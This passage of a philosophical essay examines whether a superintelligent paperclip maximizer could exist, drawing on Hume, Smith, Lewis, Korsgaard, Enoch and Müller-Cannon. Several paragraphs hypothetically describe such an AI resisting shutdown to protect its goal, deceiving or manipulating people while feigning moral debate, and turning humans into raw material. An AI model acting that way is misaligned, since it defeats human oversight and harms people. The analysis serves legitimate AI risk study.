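A philosopher can accept any of these and reject the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) lists Michael Smith and Peter Railton as moral realists who accept the Humean theory of motivation. Someone could hold that a paperclip maximizer has an excellent reason to spare human beings, whatever it wants, and that knowing this would not motivate it. *What's Special about Humeanism* explains that grounding reasons in desires is appealing because it makes reasons the sort of thing that typically motivates people. But that argument is about what we should call a "reason", and it doesn't help predict what a paperclip maximizer would do. A valid proof of an "ought" from an "is" wouldn't help either, unless the agent cared about the conclusion.

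Hume applied his claim about psychology to minds in general: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Anyone who thinks that right and wrong bind every rational being has to show a necessary connection between moral truths and the will, however much minds differ in other respects. Hume thinks that nobody can show this, because we learn what causes what only from experience and shouldn't extend the lesson beyond it. For the same reason, experience of human beings can't prove either that moral knowledge would move every mind or that it would move none.

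### Direction of fit

The best-known modern argument for the Humean theory starts from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match what he buys, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list, and the detective fixes it by changing the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. Philosophers now say that the two lists have different "directions of fit". Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world. Desires are like the shopper's list because the person who has them tries to make the world match them. An agent that believes there are a million paperclips and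 finds only half a million should change its belief, but an agent that wants a million and finds half a million should make more.

*Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) sets out Smith's 1987 argument that every motive includes a desire. Having a motive involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit. Only desires are states of that kind. Smith also explains "fit" more literally. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring it about.

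Sobel and Copp doubt that this definition works. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. An appearance removes a contrary belief only if the person believes the appearance, and a definition of belief can't take belief for granted. Some desires, on the other hand, disappear when they seem unlikely to be satisfied, such as a fair-weather fan's desire for her football team to win. These objections barely weaken the case for the simple paperclip agent, since an engineer can identify which part of its formula holds predictions and which part scores outcomes. They matter more for a brain or a neural network. If beliefs and desires can't be clearly separated in such a mind, nobody can be sure that learning will change only its beliefs.

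### Beliefs that might produce desires

Thomas Nagel, a leading opponent of the Humean theory, agrees that a desire lies behind every intentional action. But he thinks people arrive at some of these desires "by decision and after deliberation", and that a belief sometimes prompts such a "motivated" desire with no further desire behind it. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, replies that this can't be right as stated, because whatever motivates a desire must contain a goal, and beliefs don't.

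Smith then concedes that a belief might explain a desire without being a motive for it. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain makes the road wet, will come to believe that the road is wet. The first two beliefs explain the third but aren't a motive for it. In the same way, Smith says, believing that an action would help another person might lead a rational agent to want to do it. He leaves open whether rationality requires anything like this, and insists only that the argument from direction of fit doesn't settle the question.

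This concession matters more for the paperclip maximizer than the argument does, because the critic's worry was that a belief in the value of human life would produce a desire, not that it would be one. To rule that out, a Humean needs a stronger theory, and Sinhababu, whom Bostrom cites, defends one. He adds the principle that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. An agent whose only desire was for paperclips could then reason its way to wanting steel and electricity, but never to wanting human welfare for its own sake. The thesis's defenders want this conclusion, but an anti-Humean will reject the principle behind it, and Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective does not support that principle.

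Smith also thinks that desires are open to more rational criticism than Hume allowed. Suppose a woman wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of her is one, yet has no desire to buy it. Her beliefs may be faultless, so the fault must be in how her desires fit together. Reason therefore requires at least that someone who wants an end also want the means, and a paperclip maximizer meets this requirement better than any human being.

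John McDowell and other anti-Humeans go further than Nagel. According to Smith (1989), they hold that motives may consist of cognitive states alone. In a version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a virtuous person sees a situation in the light of a whole conception of how to live, and nobody can see it that way and remain unmoved. Anyone who is unmoved has failed to see something. On this view, the paperclip maximizer would lack part of what there is to understand, however much physics it knew. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply with Yudkowsky's example of an agent that predicts with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about goodness. Even if such an agent doesn't "truly understand" goodness, it doesn't seem to need that understanding to make paperclips. McDowell's view threatens the thesis only if the failure to see also makes an agent worse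 at predicting or planning.

Some anti-Humeans say that a moral belief is both a belief and a desire, which philosophers have nicknamed a "besire". Smith calls this incoherent, because a single state would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceived that its content was false. Bromwich answers that the state can be a belief with one content and a desire with another. For example, a woman's belief that adultery is wrong can, without contradiction, dispose her to be faithful and still disappear if she finds a decisive reason to think it false.

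Smith's other objection is that the belief and the desire in a besire can occur separately. People in a deep depression may keep all their moral views but lose any inclination to act on them. Bromwich complains that Smith only asserts this, and cites clinical studies in which depression distorts people's thinking as well as their motivation. Those studies weaken the example, though distorted thinking is not the same as lost moral beliefs. The example matters because a single mind that held a moral belief without any motivation to act on it would show that such beliefs don't motivate every mind.

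Both sides can usually redescribe the other's examples. The anti-Humean Russ Shafer-Landau imagines a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school and finds that she never wanted it. A mistaken belief about her own desires seems to have motivated her. The Humean replies that she must have wanted something else, such as to please her parents. This reply has support in Hume, who held that "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, stir so little feeling that people mistake them for reason.

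According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is perhaps fair to call Humeanism the dominant view, but it is unclear whether the dispute is about concepts or facts. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's original paper, holds that his arguments don't settle the central issue. Humeans can find a hidden desire behind every action if they count anything that moves a person as a desire, but then their theory can't predict that an AI would stay unmoved after coming to believe that people matter. It implies only that if the AI were moved, it must have had or acquired a desire.

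### What decision theory requires of preferences

The standard theory of rational choice might seem to offer firmer support. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function, with the agent always choosing the highest expected utility, exactly when they obey four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
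- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

None of the four axioms mentions a particular outcome. If an agent obeys them and we swap "paperclip" and "staple" throughout its preferences, the resulting agent obeys them too, because the pattern of its preferences is unchanged. The same is true if we swap a world full of happy people and a world full of paperclips.

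The axioms do rule out a few kinds of preferences. Suppose an agent cares about staples only to break ties between options with equal numbers of paperclips. It prefers one paperclip to one staple, and one staple to nothing. Continuity then requires that some gamble between a paperclip and nothing be exactly as good to the agent as the staple. No such gamble exists, because the agent prefers any chance of a paperclip, however small, to a certain staple. An agent that simply counts paperclips does not violate continuity.

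Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe a closely related version of decision theory as perfectly compatible with Hume. This compatibility does not prove Hume right, because someone who thinks that reason requires more of us can accept all the usual rules and add another, such as a rule that desires should follow beliefs about what is good.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

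The philosopher David Lewis argued that one rule of this kind can't be added. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your inclinations, because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. An anti-Humean says the belief moved you. Lewis says you had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that nobody ever claimed that only warm desires can move us.

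He then tests the rival view with mathematics. In the version of decision theory he uses, C(A) is the agent's credence in A, meaning how probable the agent thinks it is, and V(A) is how desirable the agent finds it. V(A) is an average over the different ways A might come true, each weighted by its probability given A:

$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A_i \cap A)\, C(A_i \mid A)$$

Let Å be the proposition that A is good. The "desire-as-belief" thesis is that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes A to be good, with desirability measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

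$$V(A) = C(Å)$$

Hájek and Pettit explain the simpler of Lewis's two refutations, from 1996. The equation must continue to hold as the agent learns things. If the agent learns that A is true, its credence that A is good becomes C(Å | A), the probability of Å given A. But learning A shouldn't change how desirable A is, because V(A) was already an average over the ways A could be true. So V(A) must equal both C(Å | A) and C(Å), which means those two must always be equal. Learning that A is true could then never be evidence about whether A is good.

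Evidence can easily break that equality. Let A be "Meane gets the job", and suppose you begin with the credences in the first column below. A trustworthy colleague then tells you that either Meane has got the job or it would have been good if Meane had. This rules out the last row, and you scale up the others so they again add to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
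| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Meane doesn't get it, but it would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |

Before the news, your credence that it is good for Meane to get the job is 0.6, and so is your credence in this given that Meane gets it. Afterwards the first credence is 0.75, but the second is still 0.6 (0.375 divided by 0.625). Your desire would have to equal both, which is impossible, so an agent that obeyed the desire-as-belief thesis could not accept the colleague's ordinary evidence in the normal way. Replacing "equal" with "nearly equal" doesn't help, because the two credences can differ by a lot.

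One way to avoid the inconsistency is to drop the original equation and keep only the conditional one, V(A) = C(Å | A). This is consistent in at least one form. Let Å be the same proposition G, "things go well", for every A, so that the agent desires A to the extent that it considers G probable given A. If G is instead "there are at least 500 paperclips", the equation describes the earlier agent that wanted 500 paperclips and nothing else. The equation fits any mind with one standing desire and beliefs about how to satisfy it, so Hume could accept it.

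Others object that goodness comes in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. He thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this, and that neither need accept the thesis Lewis refuted. *Desire Expectation Invariance* finds that versions with only two levels of goodness fail even without the assumption that learning A leaves A's desirability unchanged. Versions with many levels are consistent, as long as the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues against the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged.

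Hájek and Pettit suggest that "good" may mean something different depending on the state of mind of the person using it. If Å changes whenever the agent's credences change, the equation can still hold. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would then justify reading Å as "A is objectively good". *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean could also adopt a form of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause rather than by what they are evidence for, or say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealized agents.

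Lewis claimed only to be defending Hume against "one sort of opponent", and he roughly achieved that. His proof rules out a precise match between the strength of a desire and a credence in a fixed proposition. It doesn't rule out the view that believing something good gives an agent *some* inclination towards it, and Nagel or McDowell would need only that view. Even if the thesis that they match precisely had survived, it would have been a rule for rational agents, and a clever machine might break it. Whether reason can criticize what someone wants for its own sake is a separate question, and Smith (2024) revised his earlier answer to it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*.

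### If Hume was wrong

Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. Any one would be enough, but they don't all suit the paperclip maximizer equally well.

The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs made it want. Suppose that understanding human suffering gives any mind some wish to prevent it. An agent with a vastly stronger wish for paperclips would still turn people into paperclips. This argument works as long as moral beliefs don't override every other desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that they do. But this agent is not strictly a paperclip maximizer, because it has a second final goal. It would spare people whenever doing so didn't reduce the number of paperclips. It would also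 have a motive to delete its compassion, but the compassion would return if understanding suffering produced it in any mind.

Alternatively, the agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. This preserves a pure paperclip maximizer, but the agent would still need to understand human morality to bargain with people or deceive them. It would have to know that people call cruelty wrong without believing that cruelty *is* wrong. That seems possible if knowing what people call wrong is enough to predict their behavior. It is less plausible if there are moral facts that any good enough investigator would discover, and whether there are such facts is a dispute about moral knowledge more than about motivation.

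Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about what beliefs do would not apply to it. The usual paperclip maximizer is a poor example of such a system, since its probabilities and utility function look much like beliefs and desires. A system without these parts might still fill the world with paperclips, and Bostrom suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for it. But it is hard to say what it would mean for this process to have a final goal, and he claims only that such a system would rescue the thesis if somebody could build it.

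### An agent that asks only factual questions

Yudkowsky takes a different lesson from Hume, that we can separate questions of simple fact from questions about what is better. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether we ought to go outside. This is weaker than the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", which his argument doesn't need. A paperclip maximizer only has to answer questions of fact about its policies, so being bad at ethics needn't make it worse at answering them.

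Yudkowsky prefers to say that the agent has no version of "better" at all, rather than that "makes more paperclips" plays the role in its thinking that "better" plays in ours. He thinks that if we give the agent its own version of "better", people will ask why such an intelligent being doesn't notice that ours is more justified. On this view, when the agent takes a person apart for their atoms, it isn't claiming that human life has little value, and it doesn't disagree with the person about what it ought to do. Its behaviour is evidence only that taking people apart leads to more paperclips. For the same reason, we would learn nothing from its success about whether all values are equally arbitrary.

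Yudkowsky's description of an agent built entirely out of factual questions is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the orthogonality thesis implies moral relativism. But it leaves out what makes the agent act, as Hume's own argument helps to show. The fact that a certain policy would produce the most paperclips doesn't make the machine carry it out. The machine has to be built to carry out whichever policy would produce the most, and a Humean would call that feature a desire. The agent's aims therefore conflict with ours, even if it denies no statement about value that we accept.

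The reading also assumes that the facts the agent investigates do not include facts about value. Some moral realists think that moral facts are ordinary facts. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer could investigate what is good whenever the answer would help it predict people. It might come to agree with us about the value of human life, but it would keep making paperclips unless that belief motivated it.

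## Whether a rational agent must reject a pointless goal

If Hume was right that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake, then a paperclip maximizer that knows all the facts has nothing to correct. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Long before the paperclip example, philosophers imagined people with pointless or horrible aims to test whether what someone wants for its own sake can be unreasonable.

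### Grass, radios and a saucer of mud

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says we would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, counting grass is what is good for him. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life it would be rational for them to choose, and the example shows how little this definition restricts the plan's content.

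Like the paperclip maximizer, the grass counter uses great ability to support a trivial pursuit. But he enjoys counting, and enjoyment is an ordinary reason for doing things. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who turns on any radio he sees is off, without enjoying it. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. He is just disposed to turn radios on. Quinn thinks this disposition gives the man no reason to do it, and concludes that bare dispositions can't provide reasons. If Quinn is right, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to make paperclips, but he still assumes in his example that someone could have such a disposition.

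Elizabeth Anscombe's example is more of a threat to the orthogonality thesis. In *Intention* (1957), a man says that he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says it isn't for anything, and he can't name anything desirable about it. Anscombe thinks we then can't understand him as wanting it. A paperclip maximizer couldn't explain what is good about paperclips either, so by this test its goal isn't intelligible as a goal. But Anscombe relaxes the test for a man who goes after objects, keeps them near him and fights off anyone who tries to take them. She thinks he may be an idiot, but he recognizably wants to own them. A paperclip maximizer would go to far more trouble for paperclips, so it seems to pass the relaxed test.

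Allan Gibbard's "coherent Caligula" is an imagined agent who wants to cause as much suffering as possible and makes no mistakes of fact or logic. Gibbard used him against Christine Korsgaard's argument that consistent thinking leads to morality. Caligula's goal is easy to understand. If such an agent is possible, consistency can't rule out a horrible goal, and it is hard to see how it could rule out a merely silly one.

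### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's example is a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the slightest pain on another day. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, because what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and the day of the week makes no difference to that.

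The trouble with the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is partly that his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he wants to cancel it. Sharon Street, who defends such people in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), points out that his earlier and later selves work against each other. A paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, because its goal is the same every day. A fairer comparison would be a maximizer that gives no weight to paperclips made on Tuesdays. It might do its maintenance on Tuesdays, which would look odd, but it could obey all the axioms of decision theory and would have no reason to change its goal.

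Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. In one of her examples, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator that would help her count. Street thinks Ann is wrong about the calculator but not about the grass. She also accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks this is easier to accept once we imagine such a being in detail and see how little it resembles any actual person.

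Street describes a man called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but is detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way and no longer seems irrational. Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street has changed the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He seems to be avoiding suffering, like everyone else, and he just happens not to suffer on Tuesdays.

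Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On the Tuesday, Indy would be tricked into thinking it was Wednesday, so his detachment couldn't help him. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as ever.

That last judgment is an intuition, and Street could reject it. But the test shows that she made Indy seem reasonable by giving him a sensible motive underneath the strange one. She can't do this for the paperclip maximizer, which by definition has no other motive. She has to say that for this agent paperclips really are what matters. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, tries to make Street's approach less permissive by treating a moral judgment as objective if it holds from every standpoint. If "every standpoint" includes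 those of all possible minds, a coherent paperclip maximizer would make that standard very hard to meet.

Parfit would say that the maximizer has a decisive reason to spare human beings and fails to respond to it, whereas Street would say that it has no reason to spare them unless doing so leads to more paperclips. Both could still accept that the maximizer could exist, and both could predict the same behaviour from it. As Bostrom points out, Parfit's Tuesday man could still be excellent at reasoning about means and ends, and he does plan his operations without difficulty.

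### Does acting at all commit an agent to morality?

Some followers of Immanuel Kant make a bolder claim. They argue that anyone who acts for a purpose has already accepted principles that lead to morality, so an agent that rejects morality contradicts itself. Alan Gewirth's version, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), asks each agent to reason in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
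2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must grant them the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. According to Armstrong, A. Kornai thought it was a worthwhile starting point for work on the morality of AI. If the argument worked for every agent, a paperclip maximizer would contradict itself by taking people apart for their atoms.

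Critics such as Bernard Williams have objected to the move from needing freedom to claiming a right to it, and the paperclip maximizer illustrates their objection. It would protect its freedom because it would predict that being switched off would lead to fewer paperclips. It could try to stop people from switching it off without thinking they were doing anything wrong, much as someone can run from a bear without accusing the bear of violating their rights. It also wants freedom for whatever will make the most paperclips, not for agents in general. It can apply that principle consistently to everyone without concluding that most people should be free.

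Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from our ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives us a reason to act. She thinks we answer by appealing to an idea of who we are, such as a parent, a teacher or a citizen. We need an identity of this kind only because we are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. So anyone who values anything must also value being this kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's own humanity. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours must give me reasons too.

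In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that an action has to come from the agent as a whole and not from an impulse within it. Agents make themselves whole by acting on principles that they could will as universal laws. The paperclip maximizer does surprisingly well by this standard. It is much more unified than any human being because it acts on a single principle in every situation, and it would want everyone else to act on the same principle.

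It is harder to say that the maximizer values its own humanity, in Korsgaard's sense of its reflective nature, since it would scrap itself for one extra paperclip. Korsgaard might say that it isn't really acting for reasons. But even a maximizer that did value its own reflective nature could, like Gibbard's Caligula, still ask why anyone else's should count. Korsgaard recognizes that acting on some law is a weaker requirement than acting on a law that covers all rational beings, and she gets from the first to the second by claiming that reasons can't be private. That claim is much more contentious than the observation that agents need principles.

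### Shmagents

Theories like Korsgaard's are called "constitutivist" because they derive principles from what makes something an agent. David Enoch objected in 2006 that such principles bind only those who have some reason to be agents. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks whatever feature the theory says all agents must have. When someone tells the shmagent that it can't act without aiming to unify itself, it replies that it doesn't care about acting and is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

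Enoch uses chess as his model. Nobody can play chess without trying to checkmate their opponent, but this doesn't show that anyone has a reason to play. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that if the building is about to collapse, the correct move in the game has no bearing on what a player should do, which is get out.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is a special case. People can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but asking whether to be an agent means weighing reasons, which is something agents do. A shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already exercising agency. Ferrero adds that Enoch's objection would work against any standard. If someone described a wider activity that included both agency and shmagency, Enoch could imagine a creature indifferent to that too, and so on indefinitely.

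Silverstein also defends constitutivism but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, because people escape agency every time they fall asleep. They usually have to act in order to escape it on purpose, but he also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. He distinguishes an agent wondering whether to remain one from a being outside agency asking a similar question. Agents can sensibly ask whether to take a nap or jump on a grenade to save their comrades, and under the norms of agency the answer can sometimes be that they should stop being agents. He argues that outside agency, questions about what one has reason to do make no sense. Paakkunainen goes further in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, arguing that agency could give agents real reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

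These replies may well defend constitutivism against Enoch, but they don't rule out the paperclip maximizer. Ferrero grants that beings completely indifferent to agency can exist, but he thinks they don't threaten his theory, because a being that doesn't ask for reasons isn't challenging anything. The paperclip maximizer could be such a being. It doesn't need to argue that its goal is justified. If it debates philosophy with people, it may do so only because keeping them talking helps it make more paperclips.

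Bostrom's thesis is about "possible agents", so a constitutivist could say it is false as worded because a paperclip maximizer wouldn't count as an agent. Bostrom could then use his more neutral term, "optimization process", and the machine would be just as dangerous. The constitutivist would have a better objection if the capacities that bind agents to morality were also necessary for planning well. Some of them probably are. An agent has to stick to plans over time, and it has to understand how people give and ask for reasons if it wants to negotiate with them. But a con artist can do both, so these capacities don't guarantee that an agent will act morally.

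### What Chalmers concluded about machines

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what the disagreement between Hume and Kant could mean for a series of machines that each design a more intelligent successor. On the Humean view, a machine's values are independent of how rational it is, so designers can hope to fix them at the start. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others. If greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, a later machine might reject the values it inherited as irrational.

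If intelligence affects values, intelligent machines would be harder to control but might also be morally better. Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers points out several ways this could fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's sort of rationality might include morality by definition and have little to do with intelligence. Even if intelligence does affect values, it might not push them towards morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but says he can't be certain.

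Like Armstrong, he notes that minds need not all keep their values separate from their reasoning. He adds that a design that separates them may not be a good route to AI. A Kantian could therefore accept that a simple paperclip agent could exist and still doubt the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the designs that work best might mix values and reasoning.

A 2015 Oxford University Press blog post argues more confidently that Hume's view applies. The post calls it ridiculous to expect programs that began by making paperclips, trading stocks, fighting wars or comforting lonely people to end up wanting the same things. It adds that even if rational agents with conscious goals did converge, a short-sighted machine could be extremely effective without being such an agent. The variety of starting points is weak evidence against convergence, since someone who believes in convergence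 expects it to happen despite that variety. The second point is stronger and fits what Ferrero concedes about shmagents.

### Could anyone tell that it wanted paperclips?

Anscombe's saucer of mud raises the question of whether an agent can even have such a goal, which is separate from whether the goal is justified. Some philosophers think that having a goal depends partly on how well one's behaviour makes sense to an interpreter. Donald Davidson argued that we can't understand a stranger at all unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true and that their thoughts mostly fit together. He later extended this "principle of charity" to values, arguing that we can identify what someone wants only if we find that they want many of the things we do.

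David Lewis showed why interpreters need some principle of this sort. Suppose a machine turns steel into paperclips. It may want paperclips and know how to make them, or it may want staples and believe that each new paperclip causes a staple to appear on the far side of the galaxy. Both explanations fit what it does, and an interpreter can adjust the strange belief to fit whatever it does next. Lewis concluded that we must also prefer interpretations that give an agent reasonable beliefs and desires, given the life it has led.

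The paperclip maximizer easily passes the part of the test that concerns beliefs, because it has many true beliefs that fit together. It would also pass an informal test that Armstrong gives in a footnote, by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The machine mines ore if its wire is taken away, and if it is offered staples, it refuses them or melts them into wire.

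Shared values are harder to find. The maximizer wants energy, accurate maps and people's trust, as we do, but only as means to its one final goal, which we don't share. On a strict reading of Davidson, this might be too little common ground for us to say that it has values at all. Lewis's version is less strict. If programmers rewarded the machine for making paperclips, a desire for paperclips is the most reasonable one to attribute to it, given its history. A more sensible motive, such as a wish to please its owners, would stop being plausible once it started killing them for raw material.

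Theories of interpretation exclude some combinations of agent and goal. It makes no sense to say that an agent wants paperclips above all else if it knows how to make them, has every opportunity, and never does. It also makes no sense to say that an agent has one goal rather than another if nothing it could ever do would show which one it had. The phrase "more or less" also allows for these exceptions, but making paperclips isn't one of them. Someone who still refused to call paperclips the machine's goal would have to say that it has an extremely reliable tendency to turn things into paperclips.

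### One kind of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at reaching given goals, but deny that in this sense it supports the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. They reconstruct that argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ. The first premise needs general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, while the second needs only "instrumental" intelligence, which serves a goal without reflecting on it.

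Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It may be unbeatable, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this wouldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning.

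Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual account, it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning, but it would not think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some goals are better than others. They list four thoughts of the first kind and ten of the second, and find the line between them arbitrary.

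Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could consider all fourteen thoughts, but that considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström says that if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, then the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false for this program, and a superintelligence would see that.

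Häggström also thinks that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but would rarely change it, because, like Gandhi with the pill, it would judge the change by its present goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximize them.

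This reply protects the definition of a paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could be one. Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of that kind is possible. His answer about negative utility has a similar weakness. It works only if words like "better" refer to the agent's own goal, but Müller and Cannon presumably mean something objective. Häggström is sceptical that moral facts could force an agent to change its goal, but he gives the idea some probability.

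He could have replied more simply that the Go program can learn much of what is on the list as ordinary fact. It can know that world domination would cause suffering, that people consider winning by bribery dishonourable, and that they will hold the program responsible for what it does. It can even accept that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because inconsistent goals would make it lose games. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary therefore falls between knowing these things and caring about them for their own sake, which is where Hume drew it and gave reasons for doing so.

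Müller and Cannon object that an AI with moral insight but no motivation to act on it might lack motivation altogether, and they ask whether such an AI would be a danger. But an AI with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to win at Go. They also say that the thesis rules out any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. In fact, the thesis is compatible with an agent reflecting as much as it likes, and rules out only the claim that reflection must lead every intelligent agent away from goals like making paperclips.

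They are right, however, that proving the thesis for a narrow kind of intelligence doesn't prove it for a broader one. Häggström says that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that all of it could serve *any* goal. A real machine, unlike the agent with the formula, has to decide what is worth thinking about. Perhaps the only practical way to build that ability produces minds that also revise their final goals, which would count against both the buildability claim and the strong form.

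In support of something like this, Müller and Cannon point out that human beings reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. But humans are only one kind of mind, and a single mind that behaved differently would be enough for the possibility claim. People who reflect on their goals also don't all end up with the same ones. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI revises it, and asks where it could stop. The orthogonality thesis suggests almost anywhere, while the most optimistic moral view suggests only one place. Häggström adds that there could be a limited number of stopping places, in which case designers would need to find out which are good and start the AI near one.

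## Whether an intelligent agent would discover moral facts and act on them

If agents that keep revising their goals all ended up with the same good one, something would have to draw them there. The usual candidate is moral truth. If people really do matter more than paperclips, a superintelligence might discover this as it would discover anything else, and change its goal. Dung finds an argument of this kind in a 2018 paper by Häggström. With every step written out, it goes:

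1. There are objective moral facts, and they condemn turning the world into paperclips.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these facts.
3. Any agent that knows them has some motivation to act on them.
4. That motivation outweighs the agent's earlier goal.
5. Therefore any sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would stop turning the world into paperclips.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis must reject at least one of the four premises. Moral realism, the view that some moral judgments are objectively true (roughly, true regardless of what anyone thinks about them), establishes only the first premise. The third belongs to a separate dispute about motivation. Motivational internalists hold that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists think that whether it does depends on what the person making the judgment is like, even if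 the connection is reliable among human beings.

| Position | Premise it rejects | How a paperclip maximizer could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-realism | 1 | There are no moral facts for it to find |
| Moral scepticism | 2 | There are moral facts, but it can't know them |
| Externalist realism | 3 | It knows the facts and doesn't care |
| Internalism about rational or normal agents only | 3 | It knows the facts but isn't an agent of that kind |
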